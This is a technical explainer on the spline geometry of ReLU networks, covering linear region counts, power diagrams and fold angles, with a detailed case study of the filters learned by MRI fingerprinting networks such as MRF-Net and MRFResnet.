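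At any layer, the centroid of the segment containing x is the sum of the gradients of that layer's units with respect to the input. At the output, it is the sum of the rows of A[x]. One backward pass from the sum of the outputs computes it, without any search through the other segments. The radius again equals the squared norm of the centroid plus twice the sum of the offsets. (The 2019 paper's final formulas for deep networks reverse the sign of the radius and add it instead of subtracting it.)

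In the first-layer segment of (2, 1), where h₁ and h₂ are both on, the unit u computes max(0, −x₁ + 3x₂). The part where u is off has centroid (0, 0) and radius 0, and the part where u is on has centroid (−1, 3) and radius 10. The squared distances from (2, 1) to these centroids are 5 and 13. Subtracting the radii gives 5 and 3, so the input belongs to the second part, although the first centroid is nearer. The output layer doubles u, which gives the segment the centroid (−2, 6). This centroid is also the segment's filter because the network has only one output.

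The points (−1, 3) and (−2, 6) both lie in the segment of (1, 2), not in the neighbouring segment of (2, 1), where x₁ must be greater than x₂. In a Voronoi tiling every centre lies in its own cell, but in a power diagram a difference in radii can push a border past a centre. In a deep network, each diagram also applies only inside a segment of the earlier layers, and that segment need not contain the centroids. Balestriero and colleagues found that the centroids moved away from their segments with increasing depth in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

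The name "centroid" is therefore misleading if it suggests an average of the inputs in a segment. For hidden layers, a centroid also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of h₂ by 3 and dividing its outgoing weight by 3 leaves the function and all its segments unchanged, but moves the first-layer centroid for "on, on" from (2, 0) to (4, −2).

### Why borders fold

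Huang (2026), in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks*, gives a formula for how a later unit's border bends where it crosses an earlier one. Let p(x) be the pre-activation of the earlier unit, and let q₀(x) and q₁(x) be the pre-activation of the later unit with the earlier one off and on. Then

q₁(x) = q₀(x) + λp(x),

where λ is the total weight with which the earlier unit reaches the later one. On the earlier unit's border, p(x) = 0, so q₀ and q₁ are equal there and the two parts of the later border meet. Away from it they differ, so the border bends unless λ is zero.

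In the worked network, when h₂ is on and h₁ is off, the border of u is the line −2x₁ + 2x₂ + 1 = 0. Switching h₁ on adds x₁ + x₂ − 1 to the left side, so the border becomes −x₁ + 3x₂ = 0. The two lines meet at (¾, ¼) on the border of h₁, where the border of u turns by about 27 degrees. One unit can also have several separate borders, as the unit that forms g from f does.

Folding also shapes the decision boundary of a two-class network, which is the set of inputs where z = 0. Within a segment, this boundary is perpendicular to the filter, so when it crosses into a neighbouring segment, it bends by the angle between the two filters. In the worked network, the boundary crosses from the segment with filter (−4, 4) to the one with filter (−2, 6), and also turns by about 27 degrees. Multiplying both filters by a small number would make the network less sensitive to its input without changing this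 angle. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that measuring sensitivity alone isn't enough to determine how smooth a decision boundary is. In a later survey, they add that the formulas for angles and affine maps become unwieldy beyond two layers, and they list simplifying them as an open problem.

### Why splines arise at all

The theory so far assumes ReLU units. Representer theorems prove that a learning problem over a very large set of functions has at least one solution with a particular simple form.

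In *A representer theorem for deep neural networks*, Unser (2018) optimizes the shape of every activation function along with the weights and penalizes each activation's total change of slope. The penalty is 0 for a straight line, 1 for a ReLU, and, for any function made of straight pieces, the sum of the absolute changes of slope at its corners. He proves that if the training problem has a solution, it has one in which every activation is made of straight pieces, with at most M − 2 corners each for M training examples.

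The proof treats one activation at a time. When all M training examples pass through an optimal network, each activation receives M numbers and returns M numbers. Its shape between these points has no effect on the training error, so it must connect them at the lowest possible penalty. Straight pieces do this, and they can have far fewer corners than there are data points. In one of Unser's illustrations, a single corner is enough for five points, and it lies at none of them. Each such activation is a straight line plus a weighted sum of shifted ReLUs, so the optimal network is a ReLU network with some added linear terms.

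*What Kinds of Functions do Deep Neural Networks Learn?* (Parhi and Nowak, 2021) starts from functions of several variables, without assuming that they are built from units. Its penalty measures how much a function bends across hyperplanes in every direction. For a network with one hidden layer and one output, the penalty equals the sum of |v|·‖w‖ over the units, where w is a unit's incoming weight vector and v its outgoing weight. Among the functions that pass through N data points in d dimensions, with N greater than d + 1, at least one with the smallest penalty is a network with one hidden layer of at most N − (d + 1) ReLU units, plus an affine term that acts as a skip connection.

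This penalty is closely related to weight decay, which penalises squared weights during training. Rescaling a unit, as in the example with h₂, changes |v| and ‖w‖ but not their product. Among these rescalings, the weight-decay penalty ½(v² + ‖w‖²) is smallest when |v| = ‖w‖, where it equals |v|·‖w‖. Training with weight decay therefore favours functions with little total bending.

For deep networks, Parhi and Nowak fix the number of layers and the number of values passed between them, and add up a similar penalty for each layer. At least one solution is again a deep ReLU network with skip connections. They note that the training problem is non-convex and that their theorem does not cover algorithms for solving it. A network trained in practice may be far from the solution the theorem describes.

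Both results also depend on penalties that favour straight pieces. Unser chose his penalty partly because locally linear activations seem to work best in practice, and he notes that penalising higher derivatives would lead to curved polynomial pieces. The theorems therefore show that a preference for straight pieces leads to ReLU networks, but other sensible ways of learning from data may not.

### When the function determines the weights

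If two networks compute the same function, they have the same gradient wherever it exists, so they have the same filters and offsets even if their weights differ. Their hidden units, activation patterns and hidden-layer centroids may still differ, so whether the function determines the weights matters when interpreting these.

The function can never determine the weights completely, because reordering the units of a layer or rescaling a unit, as in the example with h₂, leaves the function unchanged. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) proves that every architecture with at least two inputs and at least two units in each hidden layer has an open set of weights that the function determines up to such reordering and rescaling. "Open" means that sufficiently small changes to the weights preserve this property, so it isn't confined to isolated choices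 of weights.

The number of independent ways to vary the function is then the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units, because each hidden unit has one scale that can change without affecting the function. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two units and one output has 15 parameters and four hidden units, which leaves 11.

The folds help recover the weights. Where the borders of two units in different layers cross, typically only the later unit's border bends, so the function alone shows which unit is in the earlier layer.

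However, Grillo and Montúfar also constructed an open set of weights for which a continuous range of other weights gives the same function. No network with fewer units in its layers could compute that function, so superfluous units don't explain this freedom. The result doesn't establish which of the two cases trained networks usually fall into.

### Trained and random weights

The decomposition, the convexity condition and the power diagram description hold for random weights as well as trained ones, so they can't show that a row of A[x] is a good detector. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove one result about the filters that training produces, but it concerns an idealised network that can assign arbitrary filters to each training example.

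They also tested how much of the partition can exist without useful training. They measured the distance between two images as the share of a layer's units whose states differed, and used this distance to find the 15 nearest neighbours of a CIFAR-10 test image. They did this for three versions of a small convolutional network: one trained normally, one trained on randomly shuffled labels and one untrained.

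In the first three layers shown, the neighbours looked similar for all three networks. The first layer grouped images by colour and shape. In later layers of the normally trained network, most neighbours came from the same class as the test image, whatever their colour or shape. In the network trained on shuffled labels, the labels affected the grouping only after the fully connected layer near the output. Balestriero and Baraniuk judged the neighbours by eye, so the evidence is informal, but it suggests that the early layers can group similar images before learning anything about the task.

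## How many segments does a network have, and how can they be seen?

A network with n ReLU units has 2ⁿ conceivable activation patterns, but many never occur. How many do occur depends on the number of inputs, the arrangement of the layers, the training and the task.

### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, every unit contributes one straight hyperplane, and the segments are the pieces into which these hyperplanes cut the input space. For two inputs the hyperplanes are lines. A new line that crosses k earlier lines runs through k + 1 pieces and splits each of them in two. If no two lines are parallel and no three meet at one point, the first line adds one piece, the second adds two, the third adds three and so on. Counting the single piece at the start, m lines give 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2 pieces. For 45 units this is

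1 + 45 + 990 = 1,036,

out of about 35 trillion conceivable patterns. Parallel lines or shared crossing points can only lower the number.

Hanin and Rolnick give the general formula. For m units and n inputs, the number of segments is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. If m is much larger than n, this is roughly mⁿ/n!. If m is no larger than n, it equals 2ᵐ, and every pattern occurs. The same 45 units reading an image of 784 pixels would therefore have all 35 trillion segments.

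### What depth makes possible

Because f rises, falls and rises again, the single later unit in g cuts the input line at three points. Three such units with different thresholds between 0 and 1 would cut it at nine. Montúfar and colleagues use this kind of folding in every layer and along every input axis, so that each cut by a later layer appears in many copies. They proved that a network with n₀ inputs and L hidden layers of n units can have at least on the order of

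(n/n₀)^((L − 1)n₀) · n^(n₀)

segments. This grows exponentially with the number of layers. A single layer with the same total of Ln units has only on the order of (Ln)^(n₀).

For a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units, the exact form of the bound gives 16² · 16² · 529, or about 34.7 million segments, where 529 is the most segments one layer of 32 units can produce. A single layer with all 96 units has at most 4,657. The earlier bound by Pascanu and colleagues, which *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) restates, gives 16 · 16 · 529, or about 135,000. Both bounds show that some choice of weights produces at least that many segments, but not whether training finds such weights.

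### What networks have in practice

*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of about 1,150 segments for exactly this architecture with random initial weights, in the square where both inputs lie between −1 and 1.

Hanin and Rolnick had proved that something like this should happen. For a network with n inputs, N ≥ n units, and random weights and biases, the average number of segments per unit of volume in a large enough cube is at most (TN)ⁿ/n!. Depth affects this bound only through the constant T, which depends on the size of the gradients and the spread of the biases. A deep network can have many more segments than a single layer only if later units switch on and off repeatedly as the input moves. In f, the matched weights 1, −2 and 2 make this happen. Random weights rarely fit together so well, and Hanin and Rolnick think that gradient-based training also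 has difficulty finding such weights.

Their theorem does not guarantee that T stays small during training, so they checked whether it does on MNIST digits. They counted segments in the plane through the origin and two random training images. The count began near half the square of the number of units (1,800 for three layers of 20 units). Over 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the count fell slightly and then recovered. It also stayed near its initial value when they trained networks to memorise random data.

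"Few" here means few in a plane. When a network has more inputs than units, the theorem's bound is 2ᴺ, which rules nothing out, so a small network that takes images as input may still have an enormous number of segments.

Qi and colleagues also measured how much of the theoretical capacity training can use. They trained networks with three equal hidden layers on functions of one variable with a known number of straight pieces. For 16 pieces, theory rules out only networks with fewer than five units. The smallest network that learned the function reliably had 144 units. No network succeeded for 24 or 32 pieces, although the largest had 192 units.

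Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting segments exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, so a fast method could also count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are quick to check. The formula above handles hyperplanes in general position, so the hard cases must involve special arrangements. With two or more hidden layers, it is NP-hard to decide whether a network computes anything other than a single affine function. No fast algorithm can estimate the count even to within an exponential factor, unless standard assumptions of complexity theory fail. These are worst-case results, and the segments of particular small networks can still be easy to count.

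### How segments fit together

Two segments are neighbours if they share a face, the piece of border where a single unit switches. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proves that the average number of neighbours is at most twice the number of inputs, whatever the depth and width. The average is therefore at most 4 for a network with two inputs, and at most 1,568 for one that takes 784 pixels. The paper also proves that any segment can be reached from any other by crossing at most (m + 1)^ℓ faces, where m is the width of the widest layer and ℓ is the number of layers. This limit does not depend on the number of inputs, even though the number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

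In the experiments on synthetic data and three benchmark datasets, the average number of neighbours per segment approached its upper limit as networks grew. Segments that contained data had more neighbours than empty ones. A typical image therefore lies in a segment with many faces, and crossing any one of them usually changes the affine map.

### How the count changes with the task

The same architecture can produce very different partitions when trained on different data. In *SplineCam*, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) trained one fully connected architecture on MNIST digits and on the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST. A fixed slice of the input space contained 318 segments for the digits and 1,364 for the clothing. A convolutional network with slightly fewer parameters had 8,814 and 28,222. It reuses each kernel across the image, so each kernel produces many borders.

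The number of segments also depends on the training objective. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks* (Muthivhi and van Zyl, 2026) compares classifiers trained with labels to SimCLR, a method that learns without labels by giving altered copies of one image similar internal representations. On MNIST, an ordinary classifier had 12,817 segments in the measured slice and SimCLR had 4,297, but the classifier was also more accurate (88.0% against 83.5%). The gap was smaller between SimCLR and SupCon, a related method that uses labels and makes a fairer comparison. SupCon had about 7,200 segments when its accuracy was close to SimCLR's.

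Qi and colleagues found that harder tasks produce more segments only up to a point. They gave random labels to random points in a square and trained the network with three layers of 32 units for 50,000 epochs.

| Training points | Segments after training (about 1,150 at the start) |
|---|---|
| 200 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 41 |

With 10,000 points, the network failed to form a useful decision boundary. It has fewer than 2,300 parameters, so it probably could not fit that many random labels and produced a nearly constant output instead. The size of the collapse also depends on the training method. For 5,000 points after 10,000 epochs, the usual optimiser, Adam, left 452 segments, while plain stochastic gradient descent left 962, not far below the starting count. Qi and colleagues still count both as collapsed.

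Segment counts are therefore a poor measure of what a network has learned. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. The density of segments along lines through the input space keeps rising with model size, so it is unsuitable as a measure of a trained network's complexity.

### Which segments contain data

The occupied segments matter most for reading filters. Balestriero and Baraniuk counted them in a toy network with two inputs, hidden layers of 45 and 3 units, and four outputs. The network reached 98% accuracy on its 20,000 training points, 5,000 from each of four classes.

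The 45 first-layer lines make at most 1,036 pieces, and three second-layer lines can cut each of these into at most seven, so the network can have up to 7,252 segments. Without batch normalisation, an average of only 237 segments over ten runs contained any training data, with about 84 points in each. With batch normalisation, the average rose to 389 segments, with about 51 points in each, and the points were spread more evenly. Balestriero and colleagues later explained that batch normalisation does this by shifting and turning each layer's hyperplanes so that they pass close to the training data.

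Points in the same segment can belong to different classes, because an affine map with several outputs can separate classes by a straight boundary. The large segment that OpenBox found for coats and pullovers is a clearer example of this than the toy network. One region of the toy network contained points from two classes, and the network still classified them correctly. Balestriero and Baraniuk credit the affine map applied there, but they drew the region using only the states of the three second-layer units, so it may combine several segments with different maps.

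### Four ways to inspect segments

| Method | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Group inputs by activation pattern | One forward pass per input | Empty segments, and the size and shape of occupied ones |
| Cluster gradients | One backward pass per output for each input, then comparisons between filters | Offsets and borders |
| Exact two-dimensional slice | Seconds to minutes per slice | Everything outside the plane |
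| Full enumeration | A visit to every segment | Large networks, and inputs outside the chosen box |

**Grouping by pattern** takes the least computation and works for networks of any size. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating the Compositional Structure Of Deep Neural Networks*, used a variant of it on MNIST. They first grouped images by the pattern of the last hidden layer, then split any group with different predicted labels by the pattern of the layer before, and so on backwards. In three networks with five hidden layers, groups averaged three to five images, although a few had up to 2,000. Most misclassified images were alone in their groups. An image alone in its group may therefore be harder for the network to classify, but the method can't show how far away the nearest border is.

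**Clustering gradients** means computing A[x] for many inputs and grouping inputs whose filters are equal or similar. Hanin and Rolnick proved that most segments have different gradients for generic weights, so grouping only identical filters gives nearly the same result as grouping by pattern but takes more computation. A looser criterion can join segments whose filters barely differ, which grouping by pattern can't do, but the number of clusters then depends on the chosen tolerance. The method also ignores offsets. In the network worked by hand, three segments have the filter (0, 0). Clustering would join them, although the output is −1 in two of them and 1 in the third.

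**SplineCam** computes every segment that crosses a chosen polygon in a plane, often a plane through three data points. It starts with the lines where the first layer's hyperplanes cross the plane, finds their intersections and assembles the pieces with a graph search. For each piece, it computes the affine map up to that layer and uses it to draw the next layer's borders inside the piece. Repeating this through all layers gives the exact partition of the polygon and the affine map of each segment.

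Humayun and colleagues took 134 seconds to find about 132,600 segments for a single layer of 1,000 units with 8,002 inputs. Deeper networks take longer. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, finding 1,000 segments took about seven minutes. They replaced max-pooling in the VGG networks with average-pooling or larger convolution steps, so these slices are of modified networks.

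A plane is a tiny part of an image space, and a segment that looks narrow in it may extend far in other directions. Humayun and colleagues tested how much the choice of plane matters by drawing 20 random planes through each of five training images. The average segment area varied much less between planes than individual areas did within one plane. A single plane may be enough to estimate the local density of segments, but it can't show the segments it doesn't cross.

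**Full enumeration** starts in one segment, crosses each of its faces into the neighbouring segments, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. Qi and colleagues used it for the counts above and extended it to three inputs. Moving from a square to a cube raised the initial count for three layers of 32 units from about 1,150 to about 12,660. This growth makes the method impractical for images, and most of the segments it finds may contain no data.

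### What the slices show

Humayun and colleagues trained a five-layer convolutional network to tell tabby cats from Egyptian cats in small photographs. Three planar slices of its input space, each passing through three photographs, contained 60,455, 82,817 and 119,895 segments. Slices with a more curved decision boundary had more segments. Balestriero and colleagues explain that the boundary in such a slice comes from one hyperplane of the final layer, which the earlier layers fold many times. Every point in a slice is a weighted combination of its three photographs, so most of these segments apply to blended images that a camera would never produce.

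SplineCam can also follow a partition through training. Balestriero and colleagues describe a digit classifier with four layers and a width of 200. Once it classified nearly all its training images correctly, segments were dense around these images and the slope matrices there had grown. Most practitioners would stop training at this point. After about 37 times more training, the slice had half as many segments, and nearly all of them had moved to the decision boundary. Around the training images, the segments were now large and the slopes small, so the network reacted less to small changes in these images. An improvement long after the training error has levelled off is an example of *grokking*.

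*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (2024) gives exact segment counts for slices of equal area late in training. Two slices at the decision boundary had 88,362 and 123,156 segments, and two away from it had 32,018 and 33,273. These counts come from a single moment, so they show only where segments are dense. The evidence that the segments moved comes from comparing earlier and later stages of training, as in the digit classifier.

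Shorter experiments had different results. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) found that the distance from a data point to the nearest border stayed about constant while a network trained on MNIST. Humayun and colleagues found that segments around the data shrank while convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. These results are compatible with those for the digit classifier if the movement happens only much later in training.

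Why it happens so late is unclear. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) offers a partial explanation based on weight decay. Under its assumptions, weight decay limits the density of segments late in training, and in its experiments stronger weight decay usually led to lower density. The argument relies on an existing theory of grokking as a heuristic, so it does not fully prove that weight decay causes the movement.

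It is also unclear whether having many segments near the data is good or bad. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (Wei, Qi and Shen, 2026) adds segments there by pulling pre-activations towards zero early in training. This improved early accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and left final accuracy equal or slightly better. Lee and colleagues instead pushed borders away from the data to make the filters valid over a larger radius. A network may benefit from many borders during training and few afterwards, but these experiments used different networks and measured different things.

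### How many inputs share a segment?

The number of data points per segment varies greatly with the size of the network. In OpenBox's network for boots and bags, with ten hidden units, about 100 images shared each pattern on average. The toy network of Balestriero and Baraniuk had 48 hidden units and between 51 and 84 points per occupied segment. In the networks of Craighero and colleagues, with 78 to 160 hidden units, the average group had at most about five images. Each group can combine several segments, so the average segment had at most that many. In the MNIST network of Lee and colleagues, no two test images shared a segment.

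All of these networks are small. The evidence for large networks is indirect but supports the same conclusion. Adding a unit to a layer's list of on and off states can split a group of inputs that share the same states, but it can never join two groups. VGG16's first layer has 64 ReLU values at every pixel, so two photographs of 64 by 64 pixels would have to agree on 262,144 on and off states in that layer alone to lie in the same segment. Unless two photographs are almost identical, they very probably lie in different segments.

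If nearly every input has its own segment, a filter describes the network's response to one input and its immediate surroundings. The equation z = A[x]x + b[x] is still exact, but the dataset contains no second example on which to test the same filter. A filter that resembles a digit or a cat can't be taken as the network's template for that class, because other images of the class have different filters.

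The number of borders between two images doesn't determine how different their filters are. The jump at a border depends on the switching unit's weight in the output, which may be close to zero. Crossing a thousand such borders can leave a filter almost unchanged, whereas crossing a single border reversed a sign in the network worked by hand. Generalising from one filter therefore requires comparing filters across many inputs. This is easier for the MRI fingerprinting network of Golbabaee and colleagues, which has only about a thousand segments, than for image classifiers, whose filters can change sharply between nearly identical images.

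## What did networks trained for MRI fingerprinting learn?

An MRI scanner measures signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field. A radio pulse tips their magnetisation away from the field. The part along the field then recovers with a time constant called T1. The part at right angles to the field, which produces the measured signal, decays with a time constant called T2. Tissues differ in both values, so maps of T1 and T2 can help identify tissue and disease.

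Conventional methods measure one constant at a time by fitting a simple curve. To measure T1, for example, the scanner inverts the magnetisation with a pulse, and the component along the field recovers as 1 − 2·exp(−t/T1). Fingerprinting is faster because the scanner sends pulses of varying strength without waiting for the magnetisation to settle. Each voxel, the small block of tissue behind one pixel of the image, gives a time series that depends on both T1 and T2. No simple formula describes this series, so a computer simulates it from the Bloch equations, the differential equations for the magnetisation.

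### Matching against a dictionary

For their 2018 paper, Golbabaee and colleagues simulated the response for T1 values from 100 to 4,000 ms in steps of 10 and T2 values from 20 to 600 ms in steps of 2. This gives 391 × 291 = 113,781 fingerprints, each with 1,000 time points. Signal strength also depends on how many hydrogen nuclei the voxel contains, so they scaled every fingerprint and each voxel's time series to length 1. The best match is the fingerprint with the highest correlation, which for vectors of length 1 is also the nearest one.

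The possible fingerprints form a curved two-dimensional surface in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and the dictionary is a grid of points on it. Davies and colleagues call this surface the Bloch response manifold and describe matching as an approximate projection onto it. The approximation improves as the grid gets finer, but the number of points grows exponentially with the number of tissue properties. The original fingerprinting method used about 500,000 fingerprints for three properties. *Quantitative multi-metabolite imaging of Parkinson's disease using AI boosted molecular MRI* needed almost 217 million simulated signals to measure several more properties.

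Davies and colleagues suggested that local linear approximations of the surface might give the same accuracy with fewer points, but did not pursue the idea. A ReLU network trained to replace the dictionary makes such approximations, because it applies one affine map in each segment.

Real voxels do not lie exactly on the surface. To save time, the scanner records only a fraction of the data needed for each image. In the brain scan that Golbabaee and colleagues used, it sampled 732 spatial frequencies per time point for an image of 65,536 voxels. The resulting images contain aliasing, which is false structure that changes from one time point to the next. In matching, aliasing is treated as noise, on the assumption that most of it averages out over the series.

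### MRF-Net

Golbabaee and colleagues called their network MRF-Net. It has four layers.

| Layer | Inputs | Outputs | Weights | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10 | Fixed by principal component analysis | None |
| 2 | 10 | 200 | Trained | ReLU |
| 3 | 200 | 30 | Trained | ReLU |
| 4 | 30 | 2 (T1 and T2) | Trained | ReLU |

Principal component analysis finds the ten time courses whose weighted sums best reproduce the dictionary. The first layer correlates the input with each of them and outputs the ten results. The ReLU at the output mainly prevents negative estimates of T1 and T2, so the analysis of segments and filters uses the values just before this ReLU.

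For training, Golbabaee and colleagues made 100 noisy copies of each compressed fingerprint, or about 11.4 million examples. The signal-to-noise ratio was between 40 and 60 decibels, so the noise was at most about a hundredth the size of the signal. When the noise moved a copy closer to a neighbouring fingerprint than to its original, as it sometimes did, they labelled the copy with the neighbour's T1 and T2. They wanted the network to reproduce the result of matching, not to identify which fingerprint the copy came from.

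The network needs less than a sixtieth of the storage and computation of matching. Its layer sizes imply 18,292 weights and biases, whereas the compressed dictionary and the ten time courses contain about 1.15 million numbers, or 63 times as many. The computation figure assumes a search that compares each voxel with every fingerprint. A tree-shaped index of the dictionary reduced the search effort by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in *CoverBLIP* (Golbabaee, Chen and colleagues, 2018), so MRF-Net's speed advantage could disappear against a good search. MRF-Net would still need less storage, because the index requires the whole dictionary.

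The 2018 paper's evidence for the network's accuracy is two brain maps that look alike, one from the network and one from matching, without error figures.

### How they found the segments

To draw the segments, Golbabaee and colleagues computed the gradients of both outputs at every dictionary point. They then used K-means to group points with similar gradients, and coloured the groups on the surface and on the grid of T1 and T2 values.

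They justified this by continuity. The maps of two neighbouring segments agree on their common border, so if their slopes are equal, their offsets must be equal too. Neighbouring segments with different maps must therefore have different slopes, and the gradients are enough to tell them apart.

The argument is correct for neighbouring segments, but clustering can merge distant segments that differ only in their offsets. Neighbouring slopes must differ, but the difference may be small. K-means returns as many groups as the analyst requests, even if the slopes change too gradually to form natural groups. The coloured map therefore shows where the filters are similar, but not how many segments the network has.

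Grouping the fingerprints by the activation pattern of the 230 hidden units would have given an exact count of the segments that contain them.

### The filters for grey and white matter

Golbabaee and colleagues then picked the two segments that contain typical values for grey and white matter in healthy brains, and plotted each segment's fingerprints beside its filters for T1 and T2. The filters peak near the start of the series and again later. Golbabaee and colleagues attribute the early peaks to the inversion pulse at the start and the later ones to the repeating pattern of pulse strengths. In their reading, the filters peak where the fingerprints carry the most information about T1 and T2.

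This is physically plausible. On the simple inversion curve, a small change in T1 has no effect at first, its greatest effect at t = T1 and little effect much later. Brain tissue has a T1 of around one second, so the greatest effect comes early in a series that lasts about ten seconds.

However, the first layer could produce some of these peaks without any training. Every filter of MRF-Net is a weighted sum of the same ten time courses, because the first layer is the same in every segment. These time courses are principal components of the fingerprints, so they already reflect the inversion pulse and the repeating pattern. A network with random weights after the first layer would also have filters made from them. Plotting its filters would have shown which peaks come from training, but the paper doesn't include this control.

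### MRFResnet

Golbabaee, Buonincontri and colleagues (2020) replaced MRF-Net with a deeper and narrower network, MRFResnet, in *Compressive MRI quantification using convex spatiotemporal priors and deep auto-encoders*. The part that estimates T1 and T2 takes ten compressed values and passes them through six blocks, each ten units wide with a skip connection. A second part turns the estimates back into a clean fingerprint, which helps measure the density of hydrogen nuclei. The two parts have about 5,200 parameters in total, and the stated layer sizes imply that only about 1,340 of them are in the first part.

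They compared it with a kernel method, a shallow model that adds up many fixed random functions with trained weights. The test used 500,000 new noisy fingerprints.

| | Parameters | Average T1 error | Average T2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRFResnet | 5,200 | 7.19 ms (0.91%) | 1.91 ms (1.05%) |
| Kernel method | 44,000 | 29.93 ms (3.97%) | 15.84 ms (9.68%) |

Both of MRFResnet's errors are smaller than one step of the dictionary grid. They are differences from the values that dictionary matching gave, so they don't include any mistakes in the matching itself. Doubling the number of random functions lowered the kernel method's T2 error to about 7%, which is still far higher than MRFResnet's.

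The difference shrank in a more realistic test. Golbabaee and colleagues simulated a scan from measured maps of a volunteer's brain, including the undersampling, and compared the estimates with those maps. After the same image reconstruction, the T1 error was 42.9 ms for MRFResnet, 46.5 ms for the shallow kernel method and 42.3 ms for matching. The T2 errors were 8.6, 15.6 and 8.3 ms. Most of the T1 error came from steps that all three methods share, and the network's advantage over the kernel method was mainly in T2.

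Depth did seem to help with estimating T1 and T2 from a fingerprint. One hidden layer of 300 units was enough to generate a fingerprint from T1 and T2, but Golbabaee and colleagues could not get accurate estimates from shallow networks of comparable size.

### What "about a thousand segments" means

Golbabaee and colleagues clustered gradients as before and found about a thousand segments in MRFResnet, but this number covers only the surface of simulated fingerprints. The first block begins with ten ReLU units that receive ten inputs, and for generic weights these units alone cut the input space into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pieces. The other 110 units in the six blocks subdivide these pieces, so the whole space almost certainly contains many more segments than the surface crosses. Voxels with strong aliasing may fall into segments that do not appear in the analysis.

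A thousand segments on the surface would contain 114 fingerprints each on average. Each segment has two filters, each with ten weights and one offset, which makes 22,000 numbers in total. The network computes all of them from about 1,340 parameters.

Golbabaee and colleagues also show the partition after each block. It begins with a few large regions and becomes finer with every block. Spline theory predicts this subdivision whatever the network's weights, so it illustrates the theory but doesn't reveal anything specific to MRI.

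They plotted the learned filters for T1 between 1,000 and 1,200 ms and T2 between 80 and 110 ms, beside the average fingerprint in this range and the deviations from that average. The deviations are the better comparison, because a filter that estimates T1 has to respond to differences between fingerprints, not to what they have in common. But this range contains 336 dictionary entries, about three times the average number per segment, so more than one pair of filters may apply in it. The comparison is also purely visual.

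### What the ideal filter would be

Neither paper calculates what the filters should look like. The following derivation, which is not from Golbabaee and colleagues, provides a standard for judging their filters.

Let θ = (T1, T2), and let B₀ be the fingerprint at one tissue value θ₀. Fingerprints change smoothly with the tissue values, so near θ₀ they are approximately

B₀ + J(θ − θ₀).

The matrix J has two columns. The first, j₁, contains the rate at which each time point changes with T1, and the second, j₂, contains the same for T2. The measured series x is this fingerprint plus white noise. The least-squares estimate of θ minimises the squared distance between x and the approximation. Setting the derivative to zero gives

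θ̂ = θ₀ + J⁺(x − B₀), with J⁺ = (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ.

J⁺ is called the pseudoinverse of J. The estimate is an affine map of x, with slope matrix J⁺ and offset θ₀ − J⁺B₀. The ideal filters are therefore the rows of J⁺. Call them f₁ for T1 and f₂ for T2. Since J⁺J is the identity matrix,

f₁·j₁ = 1 and f₁·j₂ = 0,

f₂·j₁ = 0 and f₂·j₂ = 1.

Each filter responds to its own tissue value but not to the other. The formula for the regression weights in the first section did not need the second condition because it had only one unknown.

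An example with three time points shows the effect.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change with T1 (j₁) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Change with T2 (j₂) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal T1 filter (f₁) | 4/9 | 1/9 | −1/9 |
| Ideal T2 filter (f₂) | −2/9 | 4/9 | 5/9 |

The T1 filter gives the third time point a negative weight even though T1 has no effect there. An increase in T2 raises the second and third values equally, and the weights 1/9 and −1/9 cancel this increase. A filter can therefore have weight at a time point that contains no information about its own tissue value. Where the two sensitivities overlap, as at the second time point, it can also have a smaller weight than the sensitivity alone would suggest. Peaks in a filter are therefore only a rough guide to the informative parts of the fingerprint.

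The fingerprint B₀ does not appear in the formula for the filters at all. In these networks, the ideal filter is even perpendicular to it. A vector of fixed length can change only at right angles to itself, so if all fingerprints have length 1, j₁ and j₂ are perpendicular to B₀. The filters are weighted sums of j₁ and j₂, so they are too. (Compression to ten components changes this slightly, because it discards a small part of each fingerprint.)

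The same result holds without scaling if the signal's strength is a third unknown. *Hybrid-state free precession in nuclear magnetic resonance* notes that the derivative of the signal with respect to its strength is the signal itself. A filter whose output doesn't change with signal strength must therefore be perpendicular to the signal.

A classical matched filter in white noise responds most strongly to the signal it is designed for, but the ideal filter for T1 gives zero response to the fingerprint at θ₀, so the offset provides the entire estimate there. For nearby fingerprints, the filter adds only the difference in T1 from θ₀. Golbabaee and colleagues explicitly set the offsets aside when they described how the rows of A[x] predict T1 and T2. If the trained filters are close to ideal, their description omits most of the estimate.

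### Would training produce it?

Golbabaee and colleagues labelled each example with the result of matching, which favours the ideal filters. A network trained with squared error learns the average label for each input. Matching gives each input only one label, so perfect training would reproduce matching exactly. Apart from the steps caused by the dictionary grid, matching is the least-squares estimate, and its slope on the surface is J⁺.

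Other fingerprinting networks are trained to predict the T1 and T2 values that generated each noisy example. *Bias-Reduced Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation in Quantitative MRI* (Mao, Flassbeck and Assländer, 2023) explains that minimizing squared error then reduces the effect of noise but biases the estimates towards values that are common in the training data. This would typically make the filters weaker than the pseudoinverse, especially where a tissue value is hard to measure.

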